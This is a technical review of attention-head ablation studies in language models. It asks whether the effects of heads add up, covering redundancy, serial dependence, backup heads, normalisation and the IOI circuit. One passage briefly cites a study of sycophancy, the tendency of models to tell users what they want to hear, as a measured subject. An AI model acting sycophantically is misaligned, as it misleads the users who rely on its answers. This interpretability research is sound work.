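Quirke reported how much the log-probability fell when each of the five selected heads was removed alone and when all five were removed together. For arithmetic and digit properties in his three models, the joint drop was 5% to 24% smaller than the sum of the single drops, so the effects are close to additive, with some overlap. But he selected heads by testing them one at a time, which would exclude a pair of fully redundant heads. Effects on log-probability can also add up when effects on accuracy do not.

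The five heads may also not be independent of each other. All six models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values and differ only in their queries. Bair and colleagues sometimes found several task heads in one group, and suggest that these heads may be reading the same stored information in parallel.

### Universal heads

In Llama 3.1 8B, maths suffers most when L1H29 or L1H31 is removed. Removing either one reduces the Arithmetic score to zero. Bair and colleagues call these universal heads because they affect many tasks, and left them out of the lists of task-specific heads, so they don't count as maths heads. The remaining heads are therefore task-specific partly because heads with broad effects were filtered out.

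They found universal heads in all three Llama models and in the two larger Qwen models, always in the first or second layer. Without L1H29, Llama 3.1 8B repeated one sentence of its reasoning on GSM8K and answered every MBPP exercise with a function that tests for prime numbers. A third universal head, L0H31, attends overwhelmingly to the marker at the start of the text and may help to create an attention sink, a position that receives attention not needed elsewhere.

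The label "universal" fits some of these heads better than others. The table shows how ablating each one alone changed the score of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Head | GSM8K | MBPP | HumanEval | HellaSwag | MMLU | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0H31 | −9.1 | −25.6 | −68.3 | −32.4 | −4.4 | −0.9 |
| L1H29 | −77.3 | −58.4 | −68.3 | −49.3 | −44.8 | +0.8 |
| L1H31 | −77.2 | −13.6 | −68.3 | −47.8 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

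None of these ablations affects rhyming, and ablating L1H31 does not reduce the MMLU score. In Qwen 2.5 14B, ablating the universal head L0H27 lowers the maths score by 19.7 points and the code score by 44.5, but the general benchmark score by only 1.9. The head would therefore look task-specific if it were judged on the general benchmarks alone.

### Hazardous knowledge and multiple-choice heads

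Bair and colleagues also looked for heads that matter for performance on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama 3.1 8B, no search found heads whose ablation lowered scores much. Ablating the top five lowered the biology score from 72.5% to 72.0%, chemistry from 53.2% to 50.0% and cybersecurity from 45.9% to 43.3%.

The smaller Llama models gave a very different result. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing L0H14 alone lowered accuracy by 41.1 points on WMDP biology and 36.7 on MMLU, which left both near the 25% expected from guessing. Removing L0H16 had almost the same effect, and removing L0H22 did the same in Llama 3.2 1B. Performance on most other tasks barely changed.

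Bair and colleagues suggest that these heads handle the format of the questions rather than store knowledge. The three parts of WMDP share the same heads, which also matter for MMLU, a benchmark with a very similar structure. The score on ARC Challenge, which also tests science with multiple-choice questions, did not fall at all when L0H14 was removed. A search that used only WMDP would have found a head that seemed to store hazardous knowledge, even though removing it mostly stopped the model from answering questions in that format.

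### Do larger models localise more?

Bair and colleagues' table gives little support for their conclusion that localisation is stronger in larger models. They argue that larger models lose more points when five heads are ablated, and suggest that extra capacity gives individual heads room to specialise. But the loss rises at every step in size only for code in Llama and rhyming in Qwen. For maths in Llama, it rises from 1B to 3B and then levels off. For rhyming in Llama, it falls as size increases, and the other four comparisons show no consistent trend.

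The number of points a model loses also depends on its intact score. Llama 3.2 1B scores 32.9% on GSM8K, so it could not lose 40 points. As a share of the intact score, the maths loss in Llama falls with model size, from 69% to 62% to 52%. Only the code loss in Qwen rises with each increase in size, from 91% to 93% to 100%. The WMDP results are also evidence against the claim, since ablating one head removed most of the 3B model's above-chance score, while ablating five hardly affected the 8B model.

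The Qwen 2.5 14B results are hard to interpret because the intact model scored only 45.8% on GSM8K, compared with 82.6% for the 7B model. On MBPP, the smallest Qwen model did best. This suggests that something other than ability, perhaps the answer format the tests expect, lowered the larger models' scores. If so, ablating heads that affect the format could change the scores without changing the model's ability in maths or code.

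Ablating a fixed number of heads does favour the claim in one respect. Five heads are about 1% of the heads in Llama 3.2 1B but only 0.26% of those in Qwen 2.5 14B, so equal damage would mean greater sparsity in the larger model. A fair comparison would ablate the same share of heads as well as the same number, and would need correct head counts. Bair and colleagues list Qwen 2.5 3B as having 32 layers and 512 heads, but their code heads for the model include L33H11, which would be in a 34th layer. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* gives the model 36 layers and 576 heads.

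By contrast, *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026), which tested cumulative head removal in models of several sizes, suggests that accuracy may fall more smoothly in a 14-billion-parameter model because that model has more capacity to compensate for missing heads.

### Other studies that switch off small groups of heads

Other researchers have found small groups of important heads without using regression on random ablations, so their evidence for sparsity doesn't depend on assuming that damage adds up. However, they tested different things.

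*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) ranks heads by how much of their output can be rebuilt from the token directions for a chosen set of words. The matrix that turns the residual stream into logits has one such direction for each token. In Mistral 7B, reversing the sign of the outputs of the eight top-ranked heads for country names (0.8% of all heads) noticeably lowered performance on trivia questions whose answer was a country. Performance on other questions fell more gradually. Reversing random heads from the same layers had no significant effect.

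The approach also worked for style and images. Reversing 32 heads cut the number of toxic responses by about a third on one set of prompts and by half on another. In LLaVA-NeXT, a model that describes images, reversing 16 heads removed almost all colour words from captions, while the captions kept more than 80% of their quality score.

Reversing a head is a stronger intervention than ablating it. If a head raises the model's score for "France" by 5, zeroing the head removes that increase, while reversing it lowers the score by 5. A model might therefore perform well with the head ablated but fail with it reversed. Basile and colleagues show that a few heads can control a topic, but not that those heads are necessary for it. Country names are also much narrower than a capability such as arithmetic.

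Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, studied questions about long texts that depend on the meaning of a passage and cannot be answered by matching words. Their LOCOS method scores a head by how much it raises the correct answer's logit when it attends to the relevant passage, compared with the rest of the text. They then replaced each selected head's query with its average, so that where the head attended no longer depended on the current query.

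Disrupting 50 heads in Qwen3-8B, about 4% of the total, lowered a score for overlap with the correct answer from 0.401 to 0.000. Disrupting random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Disrupting the 50 heads had little effect on factual recall or simple arithmetic, but it did lower performance on tests that were not used to find them. Accuracy on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, fell from 0.55 to 0.08. In five of the six models tested, disrupting 50 heads brought the overlap score close to zero.

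With only the top five heads disrupted, Qwen3-8B still scored 0.321. This ability depends on a small share of heads, but far more than five. Gema and colleagues describe the set as "collectively causal" and warn against treating it as a list of individually important heads. When they ranked heads by activation patching instead, only two of Qwen3-8B's top ten stayed in the top ten.

*Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, only a few heads score highly for each of eight functions, including retrieval, calculation and inference. It compares masking those heads with masking random ones, but it calls the pattern sparse based on a map of importance scores, which may not match the damage caused by removing the heads.

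*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) tested groups of heads with different roles in logical reasoning, using the top five heads in most models and the top eight in phi-4. In Qwen3-8B and phi-4, removing the heads for one role affected MMLU about as little as removing random heads. Removing the heads for all three roles together brought reasoning performance close to zero in every model and also damaged MMLU more. The paper hypothesises that when one group is missing, heads from the other groups can still read the information the model needs.

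## Why the effects of heads need not add up

Attention heads add their outputs to the residual stream, but removing L15H13 and L16H21 together from Llama 3.1 8B probably does less damage than the sum of their separate effects. Effects can stop adding up at any later step whose output is not proportional to its input. A transformer has several such steps, and the score used to measure the damage can introduce another.

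### Normalisation

Before each attention layer, each MLP and the final matrix, layer normalisation (LayerNorm) or a close variant divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger.

Suppose heads A and B each write 3 units towards the correct answer, and everything else writes 8 units at right angles to it. The stream has length 10 (√(6² + 8²)), so the normalised score for the answer is 6/10, or 0.60. Without A the score is 3/8.54, or 0.35, and without both heads it is 0. Removing either head alone lowers the score by 0.25, but removing both lowers it by 0.60, which is 0.10 more than the two separate drops combined. This interaction of +0.10 is what a partly redundant pair would show, although neither head changed its output when the other was removed.

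Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, isolated this effect in Pythia-160M by ablating L11H10. This head is in the last layer, where the MLP runs in parallel with the heads, so only the final LayerNorm can respond to its removal. The LayerNorm made up for part of the damage, though they picked this head because it showed the effect well. Normalisation is not always the main cause of compensation. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removed the IOI name movers while fixing every normalisation divisor at its value in the intact model, and the backup heads' importance still grew about 80% as much as it did without this constraint.

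### Softmax and attention scores

A head's attention weights must add up to one, so weight that leaves one position goes to others. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair. In their example, a head attends equally to two positions with the value 1 and ignores a third with the value 0, so its output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. Ablating the first position's attention score (its number before softmax) moves all the weight to the second position, and the output is still 1. Ablating both scores moves the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0. This can make earlier heads redundant. If one draws attention to the first position and another to the second, removing only one of them leaves the output unchanged.

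Self-repair also misleads methods that use gradients, which estimate the effect of an ablation from the effect of a tiny change. Edin and colleagues show that the gradient of a logit with respect to the score of position *j* is

*s*(*j*) · Σ *s*(*k*) · (*g*(*j*) − *g*(*k*)), over all other positions *k*

Here *s* is the attention weight, and *g*(*k*) is how strongly the logit responds to the weight on position *k*. If *g* is the same at all the positions with substantial weight, the differences in *g* between them are zero, and the other terms are tiny because they involve tiny weights. The gradient is then close to zero even if those positions together determine the answer.

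Edin and colleagues looked for such cases among the most important 1% of attention weights in several models. They found some in every input, with averages ranging from 65 to 1,200 per input across models and datasets, though the counts depend on the thresholds they chose. In the Llama 3.2 1B cases, ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each one separately.

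Attention scores can also create serial dependence, because each one is the product of a query and a key. In another of their examples, the stream has the value 3, the query is 4 × 3 = 12, the key is 5 × 3 = 15, and the score is 180. Removing the 3 from the query, the key, or both brings the score to 0. The score therefore falls by 180 in each case, but a gradient estimate adds the effects through the query and the key and gives 360. Two earlier heads would be serially dependent in the same way if one supplied the query and the other the key.

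Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) corrects for all three problems when computing gradients. It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature, which evens out the attention weights so that the gradient no longer cancels. It also treats the normalisation divisor as a constant and halves the gradient at each product. On a benchmark for finding circuits, GIM averaged 2.13 on a measure of how well circuits preserve performance, compared with 1.56 for the next best method tested on every task. On a second measure, GIM only matched that method.

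The softmax correction may matter least of the three. In a related test on yes-or-no questions with Llama 3.2 1B, GIM scored 0.69 for identifying the influential words. The score was 0.68 without the softmax correction, 0.45 without the product correction and 0.36 without the normalisation correction.

### MLPs and later heads

An MLP contains many units that respond little until their input is large enough. The simplest kind outputs max(0, *x*). Suppose heads A and B each add 1 to the input of a unit that first subtracts 1. The unit outputs 1 with both heads present and 0 otherwise, so removing both heads lowers the output no more than removing one. Two units together can instead make the heads redundant, because max(0, *x*) − max(0, *x* − 1) equals 1 whether one head is present (*x* = 1) or both are (*x* = 2). L15H13 and L16H21 could therefore be serially dependent without either reading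 the other's output, if a later MLP needs both numbers in a sum.

*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) found a non-negligible interaction between a head and an MLP in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but tested it on only three examples.

Heads in the same layer read the same residual stream and cannot affect each other's output, but a later head computes its queries, keys and values from a stream that includes what earlier heads wrote. In the IOI circuit, removing the earlier heads whose signal the S-inhibition heads read does less damage once the S-inhibition heads are gone. Removing a later head can also do more damage when an earlier one is already missing, because some later heads, including some backup name movers, do more to compensate for the loss.

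### The score itself

Measuring accuracy can make heads appear to interact even when their effects on the logits add up exactly. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits and heads A and B each contribute 2. Removing either head reduces the lead to 1, so the answer is still right. Removing both reduces it to −1 and makes the answer wrong, so the heads look redundant. If the lead had started at 1, removing either head would have made the answer wrong and removing the other as well would have changed nothing, so the same heads would look serially dependent. Averaging over questions with a wide range of leads partly reduces these apparent interactions.

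Accuracy also can't fall below zero. Removing either L1H29 or L1H31 eliminates nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's 78.5 points on GSM8K, so their interaction must be about −76 or lower, regardless of how the two heads work together.

Another common score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far an ablation shifts the model's output probabilities. Gong and colleagues derive that it grows with the square of a small shift in the logits. If removing either of two heads causes the same small shift, removing both doubles the shift and quadruples the divergence, making it twice the sum of the two separate divergences.

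This complicates a result in *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. For one type of sycophancy, ablating ten heads together produced a divergence 0.96 times the sum of the divergences from ablating each head separately. For two other types, ablating the same ten heads gave 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum. The paper attributes the higher ratios to dependence between heads, but heads that shift the logits in similar directions could produce them without any dependence.

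### Splitting a joint loss into interactions

Whatever causes the interactions, a joint loss can be split exactly into contributions from single heads, pairs and larger groups. Write *L*(AB) for the loss from ablating A and B together. The pairwise interaction is

*I*(AB) = *L*(AB) − *L*(A) − *L*(B)

If removing A costs 10 points, removing B costs 5 and removing both costs 40, the interaction is 25, and the joint loss is 10 + 5 + 25. A third head adds two more pairs and a third-order term, which covers whatever the single heads and pairs leave unexplained:

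*I*(ABC) = *L*(ABC) − *L*(AB) − *L*(AC) − *L*(BC) + *L*(A) + *L*(B) + *L*(C)

The table gives an invented example.

| Heads ablated | Loss in points | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 40 | 25 |
| A and C | 10 | 0 |
| B and C | 5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 60 | 20 |

The terms in the last column add up to 60, the loss from removing all three heads. C is a backup that matters only when both A and B are missing, so removing heads one or two at a time would not reveal its role.

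The same method works for any number of heads. The joint loss of a set is the sum of the terms for all its non-empty subsets, and each term is a sum of losses with alternating signs. This is an instance of Möbius inversion. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (Jansma, 2025) compares Möbius inversion to taking a derivative, because it recovers increments from totals. The decomposition requires no assumptions about how the model works, but the number of terms grows quickly, from 31 for five heads to more than a million for the 20 heads in one of Bair and colleagues' masks.

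The sign of the interaction distinguishes redundancy from serial dependence for two heads, but not for three. If any one of three heads is enough to preserve 60 points, the third-order term is +60 and all the others are zero. If the model needs all three to preserve them, each single-head term is +60, each pairwise term is −60, and the third-order term is again +60.

Measuring only pairs can also miss an interaction entirely. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, prove this for a system whose output depends on whether an odd number of three random bits are on. Knowing one or two of the bits does not help predict the output, so all the pairwise terms are zero and the whole effect is in the third-order term. Some methods spread that effect over the pairs and give each a score of −1/4 or +1/4, although no pair has any effect.

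The size of an interaction also depends on the prompts. Jansma shows that how two inputs share control of a logic gate depends on how often each input is on. Ablation behaves similarly. Suppose a model answers correctly whenever at least one of two heads is active, and each head is independently active on a share *q* of prompts. Removing one head lowers accuracy by *q*(1 − *q*), because it matters only when the other is inactive. Removing both lowers accuracy by 2*q* − *q*², which is *q*² more than the sum of the separate losses. If each head is active on 10% of prompts, the losses are 9 points each and 19 together, which is nearly additive. If each is active on 90%, removing either one still lowers accuracy by 9 points, but removing both lowers it by 99.

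### A head's interaction with the rest of the model

Patching even a single head involves an interaction, according to Vaidyanathan and colleagues. They compare runs on a clean prompt and an altered one. They call the loss from noising a head in the clean run the natural indirect effect (NIE), and the gain from denoising it in the altered run the pure indirect effect (PIE). The two are related by

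NIE = PIE + INT

INT is the interaction between the head and its bypass, which is everything that passes that point in the model without going through the head. A head's effect in a working model is its effect when only that head has the clean information, plus a correction for what the rest of the model contributes.

For example, suppose noising lowers the logit difference from 4 in the clean run to 3.5, and denoising raises it from 0 in the altered run to 2.5. The NIE is then 0.5, the PIE is 2.5, and INT is −2. The head can do much of the task by itself, but the rest of the model largely makes up for its absence. The name mover L9H9 has this pattern, with an NIE of 0.29 and a PIE of 2.58. A positive INT means that the head has more effect when the rest of the model also has the clean information.

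Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a limit on the size of the interaction:

|INT| ≤ ‖δ(M)‖ · ‖δ(B)‖ · *K*

Here δ(M) is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, and δ(B) is the change in the bypass. *K* is the greatest curvature (the largest second derivative in any direction) of the score as a function of the residual stream, over the region the four runs span. INT measures how much the effect of changing the head's output differs when the bypass changes too, so it is the second derivative in the directions of the two changes, averaged over the region. Halving both changes reduces the bound to a quarter or less. INT is zero if either the head's output or the bypass does not change, or if their effects on the score add, as they do when everything downstream is linear.

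Experimental results support this. For a grammar task where the two prompts differed by one word, NIE and PIE ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. For IOI, the correlation was 0.919 when the altered prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used different names with none repeated. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with different, unrepeated names was 0.15.

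INT was also effectively zero throughout 99 of 129 small transformers built with Tracr, a compiler that turns hand-written programs into model weights. Tracr keeps each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so patching one usually does not affect how the model uses another. Researchers test circuit-finding methods on these models, and a method could do well on them but fail on trained models, where interactions are common.

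The same argument gives a bound for zero ablation of two heads in one layer, with the heads' entire outputs in place of δ(M) and δ(B). These outputs are usually much larger than the changes between two similar prompts, so the bound allows much larger interactions.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits as combinations of three kinds of gate, each consisting of a receiving component and the components that send it information. AND gates correspond to serial dependence and OR gates to redundancy. In an ADDER gate, the senders' separate contributions add up.

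They prove that noising misses parts of OR gates and denoising misses parts of AND gates, while either one finds all of an ADDER gate. They therefore run both, and class connections that only noising finds as AND, those that only denoising finds as OR, and those that both find as ADDER.

Chen and colleagues checked the AND, OR and ADDER classes in GPT-2 small on the IOI task by removing one or two connections to the same receiver. Removing two connections did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, but clearly more for ADDER gates. For OR gates, removing one connection did little damage. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output.

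These results show that all three patterns occur in one model, but not how common each is. Greedy search found roughly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, whereas a method that learns which connections to keep found far more ADDER connections. How a connection is classified also depends on how many connections each search keeps. If the noising search keeps many more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER connections will be misclassified as AND.

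### What an additive regression returns

Bair and colleagues' regression gives each head a single score, so any interaction it detects between heads is included in those scores. A calculation that is not in their paper shows how this distorts them. It assumes that each mask ablates each head independently with probability *p*, and that there are enough masks for noise to average out. The least-squares score for head A is then the average loss when A is off minus the average loss when A is on.

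Suppose heads A and B are redundant, so that losing both lowers performance by *d* points but losing only one has no effect. If B is off with probability *p* when A is off, the average drop is *dp* with A off and zero with A on. Each head therefore gets a score of *dp*.

For a serial pair, suppose switching off either head, or both, lowers performance by *d*. When A is off, the drop is always *d*. When A is on, the drop is *d* only if B is off, which has probability *p*, so the average drop is *dp*. The average effect of switching off A is therefore *d* − *dp* = *d*(1 − *p*), and the same is true of B.

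The table gives the scores for *d* = 40, so the true loss from removing both heads is always 40 points.

| Ablation rate | Redundant pair: score of each head | Redundant pair: predicted joint loss | Serial pair: score of each head | Serial pair: predicted joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 39.2 | 78.4 |
| 10% | 4 | 8 | 36 | 72 |
| 50% | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |

At 2%, the rate Bair and colleagues used for arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B, the regression gives each head in the redundant pair a score of only 0.8 and predicts nearly twice the true joint loss for the serial pair. A score of 0.8 would be hard to distinguish from noise, even before the Lasso shrinks it by about 0.5. More masks would not fix the distortion, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited number. At 50% the predicted joint losses are right, but both pairs get the same scores, as do two independent heads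 worth 20 points each. A search at a low rate therefore favours heads that cause a large loss when removed individually, and can overstate the loss from removing them together.

In general, the score of head A is

*I*(A) + *p* · Σ *I*(AB) + *p*² · Σ *I*(ABC) + …

where the sums cover all the pairs and larger groups that include A. A low rate gives each interaction little weight, but there are many of them. Each head in Llama 3.1 8B belongs to 1,023 pairs. If their interactions averaged just −1 point, they would lower the head's score by about 20 points at a rate of 2%.

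### Backups that look irrelevant

Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head as long as the model is intact. They construct a model whose logits are

base + [*q* + (1 − *q*) · *b*] · *w*

Here *q* is 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are missing, *b* is the backup's activation, and *w* is a push towards the right answer. A third, irrelevant head has the same activation as the backup but does not appear in the formula.

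While *q* is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever *b* is, so ablating the backup does nothing and its gradient is zero, just as for the irrelevant head. When *q* is 0, the bracket equals *b*, so ablating the backup removes the whole push. Any score based on a head's activation, gradient or single ablation in the intact model must rate the backup and the irrelevant head equally, however many prompts it uses, so a one-shot search cannot find such a backup. A search with random masks can find it in principle, because the masks remove several heads at once, but at a low ablation rate the backup's score would be tiny. This result assumes a perfectly dormant backup, and real ones may have some effect in the intact model.

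Researchers can detect a dormant backup by removing the main heads before testing the remaining ones. Gong and colleagues prove that the resulting change in a head's effect equals the sum of all the interaction terms that link it to the removed heads. In the three-head example above, removing C alone has no effect, but removing it after A and B lowers performance by 20 points (60 − 40), which matches the sum of its interaction terms (0, 0 and 20). This method takes only two tests per candidate, but researchers must already know which heads to remove first.

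### When additivity is a fair approximation

Bair and colleagues assume that effects add close to the intact model, but calculus supports this only for small changes. If two heads' outputs shrank by 10%, their separate effects would be about a tenth of what a linear response predicts for full removal, while the interaction would scale down to about a hundredth. Ablation removes the whole output, so this argument does not show that the interaction is small. The interaction can be large even if accuracy stays close to the intact level when one head is removed, because removing one head of a redundant pair leaves accuracy unchanged but makes the other head essential.

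The effects of heads are most likely to add up when the heads make small contributions to the residual stream, do not read each other's output, and do not feed into the same attention scores or MLP units. Removing only a few heads at a time also helps, as does using a score with no floor or threshold, such as the logit difference. Patching between similar prompts keeps the changes small.

A low ablation rate makes it less risky to assume that head effects add up when estimating single-head effects, because most masks do not remove two important heads together. But those masks also provide no evidence about whether the effects add up. For a short list of heads, researchers can test this directly. Five heads have ten pairs, and testing every combination takes 31 ablations.

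## What happens when groups of heads are ablated together

The most direct test of additivity is to ablate a group of heads together, then ablate each head separately, and compare the losses. Researchers have done this most thoroughly for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, where they know roughly what each important head does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated whole groups and many pairs of heads, and Aghilar and colleagues ran every combination of ten heads. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, tested small transformers trained to sort numbers.

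These studies use conflicting terms, so the table translates them into the interaction defined earlier (the joint loss minus the sum of the single losses). The interaction is positive for a redundant pair and negative for a serial pair.

| Source | Term in the source | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Positive xINT between heads | Positive |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Positive INT for one head | Negative, between that head and the rest of the model |
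| Aghilar and colleagues | Synergy | Negative |
| Aghilar and colleagues | Redundancy | Positive |
| *Gotta Catch them all* | Synergistic | Positive |
| *Gotta Catch them all* | Redundant | Negative |
| Ye | Superadditivity | Positive |

### The IOI circuit and the heads outside it

Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of prompts, each made up of an IOI prompt and a second prompt that used the same template with different names and repeated none of them. To ablate a head, they replaced its output at every token position with its output on the second prompt. They measured how far the logit difference between the two original names fell.

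| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 circuit heads | 4.75 |
| The 118 other heads | 1.44 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

If the two groups' effects added up, the damage from ablating all the heads would be 6.19. It is actually 3.68, so the interaction is −2.52 (the rounded figures give −2.51). Ablating the circuit alone does more damage than ablating every head in the model, and did so for 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

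Only attention heads move information between positions, so when all of them are ablated, nothing about "Mary" or "John" reaches the end of the prompt. The model should then have no preference between the two names, so the loss of 3.68 is roughly the whole logit difference. A loss of 4.75 leaves the model preferring "John", the wrong name, by about 1.1.

The heads outside the circuit cause that preference. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is gone. They therefore go from helping to hurting, and the difference between the two effects is the interaction of −2.52. Some outside heads may copy names without checking which one is repeated, which would favour "John" because it appears twice. A negative interaction usually suggests serial dependence, but if the outside heads merely needed the circuit, ablating them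 would have no effect without it, rather than the opposite effect.

By the same figures, removing the heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 from about 3.68, so the circuit alone keeps about 61% of it, compared with 87% in the original IOI study. That study used mean ablation and treated each head separately at each token position, so the estimate of the circuit's sufficiency depends heavily on how the other heads are removed.

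### Pairs within the circuit

The four S-inhibition heads read a signal about the repeated name from nine earlier heads: the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier head, and every interaction was negative, from −0.004 to −0.503. The strongest was between L8H6 and L5H5. Removing L8H6 alone has an effect of 1.21 and removing L5H5 alone has an effect of 1.08, but removing both has an effect of 1.79, less than the 2.30 expected from adding the separate effects. Serial dependence would produce this shortfall, since L8H6 has less to pass on when L5H5 is missing.

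All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover had positive interactions, from 0.11 to 0.63, but these heads are not redundant, because the two types do different jobs. L10H7 lowers the logit of "Mary", so removing it alone improves the logit difference by 1.25. If L8H6 is already missing, removing L10H7 improves it by only 0.62, because L10H7 relies on L8H6 and does less harm without it. The separate effects of removing each head nearly cancel, so adding them predicts almost no loss from removing both, but the actual loss is 0.60. The sign of an interaction therefore indicates redundancy or serial dependence only when both heads help with the task.

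Positive and negative interactions also appeared among the early MLPs of GPT-2 small on a second task, completing "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Ablating the second and third MLPs together caused a loss of 1.11, more than the 0.89 obtained by adding their separate losses. The first MLP had negative interactions with each of the next three.

### Rankings that depend on the direction of patching

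Interactions can also change which heads appear important. Noising a head in a working model measures its NIE, while denoising it in a run on the altered prompt measures its PIE. The table shows how differently the two measures rank some of the 144 heads.

| Head | Role | PIE | PIE rank | NIE | NIE rank | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 1 | 0.294 | 12 | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | 2 | −0.473 | 142 | −1.558 |
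| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 133 | 1.214 | 1 | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 19 | 1.082 | 2 | 1.062 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 62 | 0.451 | 7 | 0.451 |

The top five heads by NIE are three S-inhibition heads, an induction head and a duplicate-token head. None of them is in the top five by PIE, which are the three name movers and two backup name movers. Searches for capability heads usually remove heads from a working model, as noising does, so a similar search for the top five heads on this task would find only heads that detect or pass on the repetition, and none that copies the name.

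L9H9 can do much of the task alone, but L5H5 cannot. L5H5's signal about repetition is useful only if later heads can find "Mary" and "John". The altered prompt contains neither name, so restoring L5H5 there has almost no effect on the logits for either name.

The two rankings agree more closely when the prompts are similar, with a correlation of 0.996 for the grammar task but 0.15 for IOI in GPT-2 medium. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found correlations in GPT-2 small of 0.603 for a gender bias test and 0.513 for the task with years, and the years correlation fell to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. When they gradually moved a head's output from its original value to its altered value, the size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

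Using very similar prompts solves only part of the problem, because a head cannot show an effect if its output hardly changes between them. If the second IOI prompt only swaps the two names, the rankings nearly match. But both prompts contain a repeated name, so the induction heads produce much the same output on each. All four induction heads, including L5H5, then fall outside the top 26 by NIE. A study that used only this comparison would find little interaction and miss part of the circuit.

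### Every combination of ten heads

Aghilar and colleagues chose ten IOI heads: the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, L5H5, L3H0 and L4H11. They mean-ablated all 1,024 subsets of these heads and left the other 134 heads intact. They measured the logit difference on 30 prompts for each of five random seeds. The experiment took about 21 minutes on one ordinary processor.

A pair of heads can interact differently in each of the 256 on/off combinations of the other eight heads. For each pair, Aghilar and colleagues recorded the strongest serial dependence and the strongest redundancy across these combinations. The table gives the averages for some pairs of roles.

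| Roles | Number of pairs | Strongest serial dependence | Strongest redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction and previous token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Induction and name mover | 3 | 0.201 | 0.203 |
| Induction and duplicate token | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

Serial dependence was stronger than redundancy in 35 of the 45 pairs. The clearest redundancy was between L5H5 and L3H0, which makes sense because both signal that a name has been repeated. The clearest serial dependence was between L5H5 and the S-inhibition heads. This agrees with the pairwise tests above, although those used a different kind of ablation. The paper describes pairs with the same role as mostly redundant, but its own figures for name movers and S-inhibition heads show more serial dependence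 than redundancy.

Two name movers, or a name mover and an induction head, can be redundant in one setting and serially dependent in another. Testing a pair in the intact model gives only one of the 256 possible results. The figures show how much interactions can vary, but they are extremes and don't indicate the usual size. The largest of 256 noisy measurements will also tend to overstate the interaction.

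The analysis also covered 26 heads, 23 of them from the original circuit. Of the 325 pairs, 204 had stronger serial dependence and 121 had stronger redundancy. Pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover were strongly redundant by this measure, with an average margin of 0.877. Positive interactions in pairs of this kind come from a harmful head relying on a helpful one, so "redundancy" is again a misleading name for them.

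Aghilar and colleagues describe L9H9, L10H0 and L4H11 as nearly invisible to patching one head at a time. They ablated all ten heads and then restored one at a time, which changed the logit difference by −0.05, −0.24 and −0.02 respectively. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead removed the same heads one at a time from a working model and measured losses of 0.29, 0.38 and 0.45. A search that removes single heads would therefore have a good chance of finding them.

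The result for L9H9 also seems to contradict its PIE of 2.575, but the two tests restore the head in different ways while other heads are missing or altered. To measure the PIE, Vaidyanathan and colleagues inserted the output that L9H9 had produced on the original prompt, when the S-inhibition heads were working. Aghilar and colleagues let L9H9 compute a new output without those heads, so they tested what it can do without the signal that steers it away from "John".

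### Groups that copy text or agree with users

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) selected 30 heads in GPT-2 small from the model's weights alone, by looking for heads that write in directions other heads read. The group included the five known induction heads. Wang then gave the model prompts made of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much better it predicted the copy than the first block. Mean-ablating the five induction heads removed 60.8% of this advantage, while ablating all 30 heads removed 94.7%. Ablating random groups with the same number of heads in each layer as the group of 30 removed a median of 1.9%.

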